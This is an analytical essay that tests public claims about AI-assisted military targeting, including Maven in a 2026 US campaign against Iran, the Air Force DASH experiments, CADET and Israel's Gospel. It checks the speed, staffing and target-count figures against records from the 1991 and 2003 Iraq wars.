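In a video released on March 11, 2026, twelve days into the US campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that advanced AI tools can shorten work from "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also did not name a process or say when the timing starts, so nobody can estimate *p* or *s*.

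Cooper said that the tools sift through data in seconds and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. If that decision takes two minutes, a process that used to take a day would still take at least two minutes, even if software did everything else instantly. So Cooper's claim can be true of the steps before the decision, but not of a strike from beginning to end.

Whether sifting data was the bottleneck depends on the target. Planners may have had a fixed command post's coordinates for years, so the delay probably came from waiting for aircraft, weapons and approval, and from the flight itself. For a mobile launcher somewhere in thousands of hours of video, sifting may well have been the bottleneck, because without software analysts might never have watched the right hour. In that case, the software did more than save time, because the old process would never have found the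 launcher.

Cooper's claim became slightly stronger as others repeated it. He had said what the tools "can" do. In November, Patricia Brennan wrote for The Washington Institute that AI "had helped compress" processes that previously took hours or days, describing something that had already happened.

*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports testimony that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May. Conley said his people realized on the first day of the war that Iranian threats put MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft at risk. Top Secret national intelligence contained warnings, but crews could receive them only at the lower Secret level. He said people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to move the information to a cockpit or a drone's ground station, but nine crew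 members used AI "bots" to convert the data and deliver it in two or three seconds.

That makes the step between 400 and 900 times faster. How much this speeds up the whole warning depends on how long the other steps take. If sensors and analysts needed five minutes to recognize a missile battery and the crew needed one minute to react, cutting a 25-minute transfer to seconds shortens the warning from 31 minutes to six. If recognizing the battery took two hours, the total falls only from 146 minutes to 121.

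The first case seems closer to what Conley described, since he spoke of intelligence that already existed and had to reach the crew. A drone flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than 80 miles in 25 minutes, so it could be inside a battery's range before its operators heard of the battery, when a warning would be of little use. Of the two claims, only Conley's is about a step that was plausibly the bottleneck. It is also the better claim because it gives the task, the old time and the new time.

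It is less clear how much of the gain came from AI. Conley said that his team had put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", so people stopped handling each item at the same time as software took over the conversion. Part of the old 20 to 30 minutes may have been spent checking that an item was safe to release at the lower level. A simple program that copied only a threat's type and position might have saved nearly as much time. Conley gave no error rate for either the old method or the new one.

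He also said his command has data indicating that the tool "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. Seck quotes no number, and notes that hostile fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft. To support the claim, the command would need to count the warnings that led crews to change course, then estimate how many of those aircraft would otherwise have been hit. The count is simple, but the estimate would depend heavily on a model of Iranian air defenses.

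### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The most widely repeated staffing claim comes from CSET's 2024 case study of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters that developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The study's author, Emelia Probasco, wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which she said was widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used "roughly 20 people", while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

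Probasco cites sources for many of her facts but not for these two numbers. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps without quoting them by name. Under an agreement with the team, the corps also shared data and gave the researchers access to training. The figures most likely came from the corps itself.

The phrase "benefitted from" is loose, but official records from 2003 suggest what it refers to. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the U.S. Air Force's statistical summary of the air war, lists 1,966 people in the coalition's air operations center in Saudi Arabia on March 21, up from 672 before the war. These are probably the 2,000, and they ran the entire air campaign. Over 30 days they directed more than 41,000 flights by about 1,800 aircraft. They also managed the airspace, scheduled the tankers that passed 417 million pounds of fuel, planned leaflet drops, and oversaw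 55 search-and-rescue missions. *CFACC provides guidance for coalition air campaign* (2003), by the official Navy journalist Stutz, calls the center the "central nervous system" of all air and space operations in the war.

The cell that handled urgent targets was a small part of it. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article by Orban from the time, says the cell had a 25-person team. Comparing cell with cell, the ratio is 20 to 25.

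That comparison is too harsh on Maven. The 25 may have been a single shift, and the cell had to work with other planners in the center before any attack was approved, so some of the other 1,900 people contributed to each strike. A fair baseline lies between 25 and 1,966, probably much nearer 25, since crews scheduling tankers or dropping leaflets did little for urgent targets.

A count that includes everyone who helped the 2003 cell should also include everyone who helped the corps' 20 soldiers. Those soldiers relied on satellite operators, firing units and many software engineers. CSET confirmed that at least 21 companies worked on the system, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Engineers from the companies sat with soldiers during the exercises to teach them the software and collect complaints.

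Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. If it was the number of urgent targets, the standard was fairly low. The Air Force counted 156 missions in 30 days, about five a day, against what it called time-sensitive targets, which were leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Another 686 missions diverted aircraft already in the air to hit other mobile or important targets, bringing the total to 28 a day, or little more than one an hour.

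If the gain was in speed, the 2003 cell was harder to beat. Major Alex Koven, who directed its operations, told Orban that it had sometimes got support to special forces teams "within two to three minutes". In 2000 General John Jumper, who then led Air Combat Command, had set a goal of destroying newly found targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. In its best cases, presumably with aircraft close by, the cell already worked at that speed without modern AI.

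An exercise can't reproduce what made the 2003 work hard. The Scarlet Dragon exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open on the corps' home base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In 2003, the staff in Saudi Arabia had to keep their own aircraft and troops out of the way of each strike. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) adds that before a strike they estimated the danger to civilians and looked for ways to reduce it. They did this for weeks, against an enemy whose air defenses fired more than 1,600 missiles and rockets. Twenty people might keep up a similar pace for an afternoon but be exhausted by the fourth day.

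The exercises still have some value as evidence. The soldiers went through the actual steps, from searching imagery to firing, and the corps soon used the system in connection with a real war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to a targeting cell in Europe that passed information to the Ukrainians. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the AI was poor at first because it wasn't adapted to snow or tanks, and that the team called on Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. Later, the time between an American detection of a target and Ukrainian action against it sometimes shrank to seconds. This is one of the few wartime claims that covers several steps, though it describes only the best cases.

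The corps has also compared its current speed with its own early results. Brigadier General John Cogbill, its deputy commander, told a conference in 2024 that passing target data digitally took 743 minutes in the first exercise and later took less than one. Army Times reported both figures. The improvement is real, but the baseline is a prototype's first trial, which was slower than practice in 2003, when no commander would have waited twelve hours for a message about a tank.

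Later writers have made the staffing claim stronger. Probasco's own conclusion says that the corps managed with "two thousand fewer staff". Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had handled the same workload. In July 2026, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) credited a 20-person team with what "had required a team of 2,000" in 2003. "Required" means that a smaller team could not have done the job, which nothing in the original supports. CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and it probably is.

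A better comparison should now be possible because Central Command ran a major air campaign in 2026 with Maven in regular use. Researchers could divide the number of people in its air operations center by the number of flights it directed, then compare the result with the 2003 figures. Any difference would still reflect 23 years of other improvements as well as AI, but the comparison would be between whole centers in wartime.

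### Eighty targets an hour, and a thousand

A more modest claim, which has attracted less attention, comes from a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article. Manson reported that an Army targeter could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The targeter was estimating his own work, and 80 was a peak rate.

The claimed saving is believable partly because it is small. The time for each target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds, which makes the targeter about 2.7 times faster. If the software's part now takes no time, the bottleneck formula implies that it used to take 62.5 percent of the two minutes, and that the targeter spends the remaining 45 seconds reading the screen and deciding. He can't go much faster unless he thinks less about each target. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds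 up.

The third figure, 1,000 decisions an hour, has never been a measurement. CSET wrote in 2024 that Army leaders "hope" Maven will help firing units make a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", so the thousand includes decisions to reject a target. An Army Times headline said small teams "may" probe 1,000 targets an hour. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* wrote that the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes, which presents the hope as an existing capability and counts rejected targets as proposed ones.

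On arithmetic alone, a 20-person cell could meet the goal of a thousand decisions an hour if 12 or 13 of its members did nothing else and each made 80 an hour. At 30 an hour each, it would take 33 people.

It is unclear what a force would do with 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In the 30 days covered by the Air Force's 2003 summary, coalition aircraft and missiles struck just under 20,000 aim points, about 28 an hour. At 1,000 decisions an hour, staffs that approved every target would get through the month's aim points in 20 hours. Planners in 2003 had also put more than 25,000 aim points on their priority list, so the campaign wasn't obviously short of targets. Some strikes hit targets that pilots found themselves, so the two counts don't match exactly, but the aircraft and bombs would have run out long before the list did. A very high decision rate makes more sense in the opening hours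 of a war against a large, fast-moving enemy with thousands of missiles or drones ready to fire. Dismissing wrong targets quickly may then matter as much as choosing the right ones.

### CADET against human planners

Tests in which people did the same work without the software provide much better evidence about time and staff. An early test was of CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, which the Army and DARPA funded from the late 1990s. It was a rule-based planner, like the scheduling software used in the Gulf War. An officer sketched a brigade's attack and stated its main goals. CADET then broke the goals into hundreds of smaller tasks, assigned units and times to them, and estimated losses, fuel use and the enemy's likely reactions. A run took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

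CADET's developers tested it in the early 2000s. *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, by Ground, Kott and Budd, describes the test, which used five brigade-attack scenarios from past Army exercises and the plans that human staffs had produced for them. Each plan was a synchronization matrix, a table that shows what every part of the brigade does in each period of the battle. CADET produced matrices for the same scenarios, and a retired officer reviewed them and changed or deleted at most 3 percent of the entries. The researchers then put all the matrices in the same visual style and gave them at random to nine active-duty officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, who graded them from 0 to 10 without being told that software might have made some of them.

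The human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's averaged 4.2. CADET did better in two scenarios, worse in two and tied in one. The human plans took about 16 person-hours each, and CADET's took about 0.4, nearly all of it for the retired officer's review. CADET therefore cut labor about fortyfold, but it cut elapsed time only about tenfold. Four or five officers had worked side by side for three or four hours on each human plan, while the review took about 20 minutes.

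The CADET test was better designed than anything behind the Maven figures. It used the same problems for both sides, hid the plans' origin from the judges, and graded quality as well as speed. Its weaknesses are also easier to see. Each judge graded only four packages, for 36 grades in all, and the grades were so scattered that the test could easily have missed a true gap of a full point in either direction. The 16 person-hours were an estimate by people who had watched many such exercises, and nobody timed these staffs. The developers also ran the test. CADET's plans matched the staffs' plans, but the judges scored both below the middle of the scale.

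The test also left out what a staff learns by planning. Officers who have argued for three hours about when the artillery must move understand the reason for the timing and can adapt when the plan fails. Ground and colleagues noticed that their users had trouble understanding the computer's matrix, even in a familiar layout, and wondered whether such a table works mainly as shorthand for the thinking of the people who made it. If a staff needs an hour to understand a plan that took 20 seconds to make, the end-to-end time should include that hour.

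### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran a similar comparison in 2025 with newer tools. It held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, six companies and one in-house team watched military crews solve problems unaided, spent two weeks building software to help them, and then tested it. The Air Force says it compared people working with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

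The Air Force claimed a sevenfold speed-up in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people make, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The table gives the main results of the other two experiments. They come from Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the program, and from two official Air Force articles by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

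| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Choosing a weapon and aircraft for a known target | Planning across air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare |
| People alone | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Less than a minute |
| Usable plans, people | "On par" with the software | 48 percent |
| Usable plans, software | 70 percent for one tool | 97 percent for the best tool |

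Breaking Defense calculated that the software in DASH-2 produced 400 times as many plans in a given time as people did. The wait for a set of plans fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, which is 120 times faster. Neither number includes the time needed to check the plans. Claude said that not all of them were viable and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Errors like that are harder to catch than absurd ones, because the checker has to know the weapon and think of the weather.

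The time saved depends on how long each plan takes to check and how many the officer checks. If checking takes a minute per plan, an officer who compares all ten spends ten minutes, and the process is 1.6 times faster than before. At two minutes per plan, it is slower than before. If she stops at the first workable plan, 70 percent are sound, and each takes a minute to check, she will check between one and two on average and finish about ten times faster than an unaided crew, still far short of 400 times.

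The same problem affects the most impressive figure in the Air Force's article. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading one company's solutions at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours. Most of this output has no value to a commander unless additional software ranks the options well.

DASH-3 produced the strongest result for AI, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the program, explained why. He told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organizers had deliberately pushed the human participants beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but they had an hour for problems that included a drifting Navy ship and a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant had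 two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the usual data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and only the people forgot parts of it.

The 48 percent therefore comes from people performing close to their worst. They would presumably have done better in a familiar job with their usual data, though nobody has published how much better. But war also presents tired people with unfamiliar problems, so a tool that keeps its quality in those conditions is valuable.

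The 97 percent has the opposite bias because it compares the best of seven tools with the average for people. Choosing the best human crew would have raised the human figure too. The company behind that tool had also cleaned up the data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "less than a minute" leaves out the hours this took, and an enemy may not allow time for it. Organizers also added the weather by hand, as announcements of closed airfields and delays, so DASH-3 did not fully test the weakness that Claude described in the DASH-2 plans. Henley does not report who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The CADET researchers had hidden this from their judges more than twenty years before.

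Neither Air Force article gives the figure a commander would want, which is how long a crew takes to use the software, check its plans and pick one. The closest evidence comes from First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3 and described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The total time must include the time crews spend on the other 20 percent.

The experiments continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a July battle-management trial, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a new DASH experiment in September.

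Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 steps take equal time, making that one instant speeds up the whole process by about 8 percent. If that step accounts for half the total time, making it instant doubles the speed. The Air Force hopes to build software for the other 12 steps, and the gain would then depend on the steps that still need a person.

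## Targets struck

A force that plans faster can in principle hit more targets, and the number of targets struck has become the best-known claim about AI's payoff in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, and officials partly credited the Maven Smart System. There is little reason to doubt the totals, but it is harder to judge how much credit Maven deserves, because "target" is a loosely defined unit and a force can strike a long list of targets without help finding them.

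### Targets, aim points, strikes and sorties

A target is whatever planners list as one thing to attack, from a single missile launcher to an air base several miles across. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, defines the other common units more tightly. An aim point is the spot on a target where planners want a bomb to land. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. A strike is the delivery of weapons on one target by one aircraft or missile during one sortie.

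Suppose eight fighters, each carrying four guided bombs, attack an air base and a nearby radar station, supported by two tankers and two jamming aircraft. Each fighter drops three bombs on the base and one on the radar station, and every bomb has its own aim point. A briefer could describe this raid with any of five totals.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Targets | 2 |
| Sorties by the fighters | 8 |
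| Sorties, including the support aircraft | 12 |
| Strikes | 16 |
| Aim points | 32 |

The number of targets struck in a real raid also depends on what is counted. On the first night of the 1991 war, planners sent F-117 stealth aircraft against 37 targets with 57 aim points, and assigned 60 bombs to them. The crews reported 31 hits, on 21 of the targets. GAO found that 16 of those hits either lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, which left 15. Any of these totals, from 60 down to 15, could be defended as a measure of the night's work. Lockheed, which built the aircraft, said that they "struck 37 high value targets", which was the number assigned.

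### The claim for Iran

CSIS wrote that the United States used the Maven Smart System (MSS) "to help strike" the 1,000 targets of the first day, and called this "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley as saying that developers supply the algorithms, soldiers rebuild their procedures around them, and the result is "magic on the battlefield", so even he credited new procedures as well as the software.

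Sources have also used the figure 13,000 to count different things. On April 6, Central Command (CENTCOM) issued its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which lists more than 13,000 targets struck. Two days later, the subheading of Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026) gave the figure as 13,000 strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) did the same. CENTCOM had by then also published 13,000 as a count of combat flights. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces flew that many in the first month and struck 12,300 targets.

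CENTCOM probably counts something close to a single aim point as a target, such as one launcher, one radar or one building. Admiral Cooper, its commander, said less than 100 hours into the war that his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, according to Israel National News. That is about one weapon per target. GAO calculated that in 1991 the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target it successfully destroyed. Weapons have improved since then, but one bomb still could not destroy a target as large as an air base.

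### Ten times more than what?

CSIS gives no baseline for its claim of a tenfold increase. The claim implies that American forces could strike at most about 100 targets a day before Maven.

That number can be estimated for the 1991 war. GAO found that the F-117s' targets made up 35 percent of the first day's strategic targets, meaning sites that planners considered essential to Iraq's military, economic or political power. If the F-117s had 37 targets, the day's total was about 106. But those targets were mostly larger than CENTCOM's targets of 2026. The F-117s' targets had about 1.5 aim points each, and the 37 targets that the Navy attacked with the main types of Tomahawk cruise missile had 173, or nearly five each. At those ratios, 106 targets contained between 160 and 500 aim points, which makes the increase from 1991 to 2026 between twofold and sixfold rather than tenfold. The 1991 figures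 are for planned attacks, some of which failed, and they leave out the bombing of Iraqi troops.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the better baseline because it came later but still well before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the opening tempo in Iran "more than doubled" that of 2003. If so, American forces could already strike nearly 500 targets a day in 2003, and the tenfold claim is wrong by a factor of about five. Cooper said only that the first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale", and Israel National News quoted him without including what he was comparing them to.

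Over a whole campaign, the comparison with earlier wars depends almost entirely on the unit being counted. In Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days comes to about 340 a day. The table compares that pace with three counts from the earlier wars, two from GAO and one from the Air Force's summary of the 2003 war.

| Count from the earlier war | Pace then | Pace in Iran, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic targets, Iraq 1991 | 862 in 43 days, or 20 a day | 17 times as fast |
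| Aim points, Iraq 2003 | Just under 20,000 in 30 days, or about 660 a day | Half as fast |
| Strikes on Iraqi ground forces, 1991 | About 37,500 in 38 days, or 990 a day | A third as fast |

If "strikes" in the retellings is taken literally, the last row is the right comparison, and the AI-assisted campaign was far slower than one from 1991. The middle row is the fairest of the three because CENTCOM's targets look most like aim points, but it puts the 2026 force at a disadvantage. The 2003 figure includes allied aircraft and a month of support for advancing ground troops. The 2003 coalition also had about 1,800 aircraft, while Cooper listed 200 fighters, two carriers and an unstated number of bombers. Hitting half as many aim points with a much smaller force may well be more efficient.

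Much of that gain would come from the weapons. In 1991, 92 percent of the munitions were unguided. Navy aircraft dropped an average of 15 unguided bombs in each attack on a bridge, compared with about three when the bombs were laser-guided. An F-117 carried two bombs, while a B-1, one of the bombers CENTCOM used against Iran, can carry 24 one-ton bombs that steer themselves to separate coordinates. A planner working from a paper list could strike far more aim points with a B-1 today than with any aircraft of 1991.

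### Old lists and new ones

Suppose two air forces each strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war. The first works from a list that its staff compiled over ten years. The second starts without a list, and its analysts and software identify all 1,000 targets that morning. The headlines would be identical. Without the software, the first force would still strike nearly 1,000 targets, though its staff may take longer to match them with aircraft, while the second might strike 100.

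The same total could therefore reflect almost no gain from AI or a tenfold gain, and telling which requires checking when each target was added to the list. The two lists are also prone to different errors. Buildings on the old list may have changed use, and outdated intelligence is among the reported causes of the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. The new list will be more current, but people have had little time to check it.

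The 1991 war was close to the first case. In late August 1990, planners had 84 strategic targets for the opening two or three days. By the eve of war, in mid-January, they had 476. GAO attributes the growth mainly to the arrival of more aircraft, which let the coalition hit more targets at once, and to the intelligence planners gathered during the months of waiting. The number of aircraft helped determine the length of the list, but people who credit a high strike total to target-finding software assume the reverse.

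The best evidence for Iran comes from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said on April 8 that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. In a Pentagon briefing published by Iran Watch, a speaker gave the examples of a new launcher, a new location and a new troop formation. The remaining 9,000 or so targets, nearly 70 percent, were planned in advance.

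These figures put a limit on how much the software can have added by finding new targets. Call the total number of targets struck *N*, the number of dynamic ones *D*, and the share of those that the force would have missed without the software *c*. The gain is then

gain = *N* / (*N* − *cD*)

If the force would have missed every dynamic target without Maven, *c* is 1 and the gain is 13,000 / 9,000, or about 1.4. If it would have missed half, the gain is about 1.2. A tenfold gain would require the force to have struck only 1,300 targets without Maven. Maven would then have to account for all 4,000 dynamic targets and 7,700 of the 9,000 planned ones.

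A planned target need not be an old one, since staff can use Maven on Wednesday night to plan Thursday's strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited the platform with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons. Putting an existing list in order is useful, but less so than creating one, and the distinction matters a great deal on the first day. The operation began at 1:15 a.m. on February 28, after what Cooper called the largest American buildup in the region in a generation. Crews in the first wave must have had their targets before they took off, and staff had weeks to prepare them. Software that writes such a list in an hour saves a lot of work, but it adds few targets that staff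 would have left out after several weeks of planning.

CENTCOM's running totals fit this account. The table combines Cooper's 100-hour figure with totals from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and the April 6 sheet. The daily rates are approximate because the totals are rounded.

| Period | Targets added | Targets per day |
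|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | 1,000 | 320 |
| To day 13 | 4,000 | 450 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

By these totals, American forces never came close to the first day's pace again. If finding targets had been the bottleneck, the pace should have held steady or risen as analysts got used to the system and more sensors watched Iran. A force that loads every aircraft and ship in advance, then has to rearm and rest, would be expected to surge and then slow down. The Navy's use of Tomahawks fell even more steeply in 1991, when it fired more than 39 percent of the main types in the first 24 hours and none after two weeks. The rise in the second week in Iran might reflect new targets that Maven helped to find, although aircraft could also fly more freely once the air defenses were weaker.

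American forces also left 20 percent of designated targets unstruck during Epic Fury, Cooper said in July, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). More than 3,000 targets remained if the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, or a little over 2,000 if only the planned targets count. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book. Both that figure and the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for are far more than American forces struck on even their busiest day.

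As with speed, the case for the software is strongest for moving targets. In 1991 the coalition tried hard to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and had no confirmed kills. If even a few hundred of Caine's 4,000 dynamic targets were launchers that crews found and destroyed, that would be a major change. The Pentagon would still need to separate Maven's contribution from that of armed drones, which the coalition did not have in 1991 and which can watch a road for a day and fire as soon as a launcher appears.

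### Gospel's hundred targets a day

The Israeli military has made a related claim about how many targets it produces, a step that comes before striking them. The Washington Institute lists Gospel among the systems that Israel has used for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023. In an interview published later that year, before the war in Gaza began, he said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11 days of fighting in May 2021, he said, its AI-powered targeting division produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

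The 730-fold rise in target production implied by Kochavi's figures comes from comparing a yearly total, most of it from peacetime, with the daily rate of a division working at full capacity in a war. The division was also new and had hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as software.

The old figure of 50 targets a year is hard to reconcile with Israel's earlier wars. The military said it struck about 1,500 sites in Gaza in eight days in November 2012, well before Gospel. At the old rate, that list would have taken 30 years to compile. Kochavi may have meant only one kind of target, perhaps the kind that takes months of intelligence work, or staff may have produced targets much faster in wartime even then. In 2021 the military again reported striking about 1,500 targets, this time in 11 days. The pace of strikes therefore fell from nearly 190 a day to about 140, although the army could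 now supposedly produce targets hundreds of times faster. By Kochavi's numbers, Israel attacked about 550 of the division's 1,100 targets in 2021, so most of the targets it struck came from other sources.

The pace did rise in the war that began in October 2023, when the military reported 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Gospel probably helped. But Israel was fighting a much larger war, and it had broadened its definition of a target, which adds thousands of targets without any improvement in software. In a 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the army now treated every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as someone it could bomb at home. In earlier wars it had treated only senior commanders this way.

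Kochavi's claim is still more informative than the Pentagon's in one way, because he separated the targets his staff produced from those his forces attacked.

### What an audit did to the claims of 1991

A target may still work after it has been struck. The 1991 Gulf War best shows how large the gap between targets struck and targets disabled can be, because Congress asked GAO to check the claims of the Pentagon and its contractors. The auditors combined a database of strikes with one of damage assessments, interviewed more than 100 pilots, and went through the F-117 unit's records bomb by bomb.

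The Pentagon had told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs F-117s dropped hit their targets. GAO found that 535 of the 1,677 reported hits, almost a third, lacked corroboration or conflicted with other data. In 96 cases the only evidence was the pilot's report, and the same unit would have scored those bombs as misses in peacetime training. Some bombs counted as hits landed as far as 540 feet from the aim point. Counting all the doubtful hits as misses gave a rate of 55 percent, so the true rate was between 55 and 80 percent. The 80 percent also left out the quarter of planned strikes that bad weather and mechanical trouble prevented. With those included, a planned strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target (0.75 × 0.55 to 0.75 × 0.80).

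The 98 percent "success rate" for Tomahawks measured only launches, and later analysis found that about as many of the missiles failed to reach their targets as hit them. Texas Instruments advertised its laser guidance system as "one target, one bomb", but in GAO's sample of 20 targets each aim point received at least two bombs, and the average was four. GAO concluded that the manufacturers' statements were not appreciably less accurate than many of the Pentagon's own.

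The GAO audit found that intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of the 862 strategic targets. For most of the targets, GAO could not say which aircraft or bomb had done the damage, because several types had been used before anyone looked. It would be even harder to separate the contribution of the bomb from that of software that suggested where to drop it.

The success rates also depended on which targets intelligence had found. Chemical, biological and nuclear sites had the highest rate of any category, with 16 of the 21 known sites destroyed. But planners had identified less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities by the end of the air campaign, so the high rate gave a misleading picture of the whole program.

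The Pentagon replied that putting two of every five bombs on target was still a "quantum leap" in accuracy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the audit for suggesting that stealth and guided bombs had performed no better than older, cheaper weapons. The critics had a point about the summary's tone, because bombing had clearly improved since Vietnam and GAO itself called the war perhaps the most successful the United States had fought that century. But the corrected figures still hold. They took more than five years to appear, and at that pace an audit of the Iran war would come out in 2031.

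### From targets to results

On April 8, Caine said that American forces had destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems, sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet and attacked 90 percent of its weapons factories, according to Salina Post's *US stats of Iran strikes included 950,000 gallons of coffee* (2026). These percentages are closer to outcomes than a count is, but "attacked" describes only what the Americans did, not what happened to the factories. All three also depend on knowing how much Iran had to begin with. That is fairly easy for ships but evidently was not for missiles, because President Trump's estimate of the share Iran had lost fell from 90 percent in late March to 82 percent in mid-May (Salina Post, 2026).

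Cooper says that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders. In March, when his forces hit their 10,000th target, Israel National News quoted him describing the objective as "eliminating Iran's ability to project power in meaningful ways". Any serious bombing degrades an enemy's power, so Cooper's later wording makes success nearly certain. Later events show that the campaign failed to meet the March objective.

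Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared a "decisive military victory" on April 8, the first day of a two-week ceasefire. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on June 17, but American bombing resumed in July. On July 17, CENTCOM (2026) announced a seventh consecutive night of strikes, against surveillance sites, underground weapons storage and maritime forces. *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026), by the Washington think tank JINSA, counts thirteen nights of strikes before Trump ordered a halt on July 24. It cites press reports that munitions stocks were running down and that the military thought the campaign was reaching the limit of its effectiveness. According to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

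Critics of the war have also made an exaggerated claim. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Axios, which broke the story, reports that Cooper was referring only to two weeks of bombing around the strait, and that in the same advice he raised the possibility of returning to targets left over from Epic Fury. He did see no point in continuing the smaller campaign, though he thought it had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. Trump had made a similar exaggeration on March 11, when he told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. American forces had struck about 6,000 targets by then and later struck 7,000 more.

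Easy targets do run out. In May, EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had prepared a further list for a possible return to war, and that most of the targets on it, such as fortified underground sites and scattered mobile launchers, would be harder to find and destroy. A force that strikes its most important targets first gains less from each additional thousand, and it reaches the less valuable ones sooner if it strikes faster.

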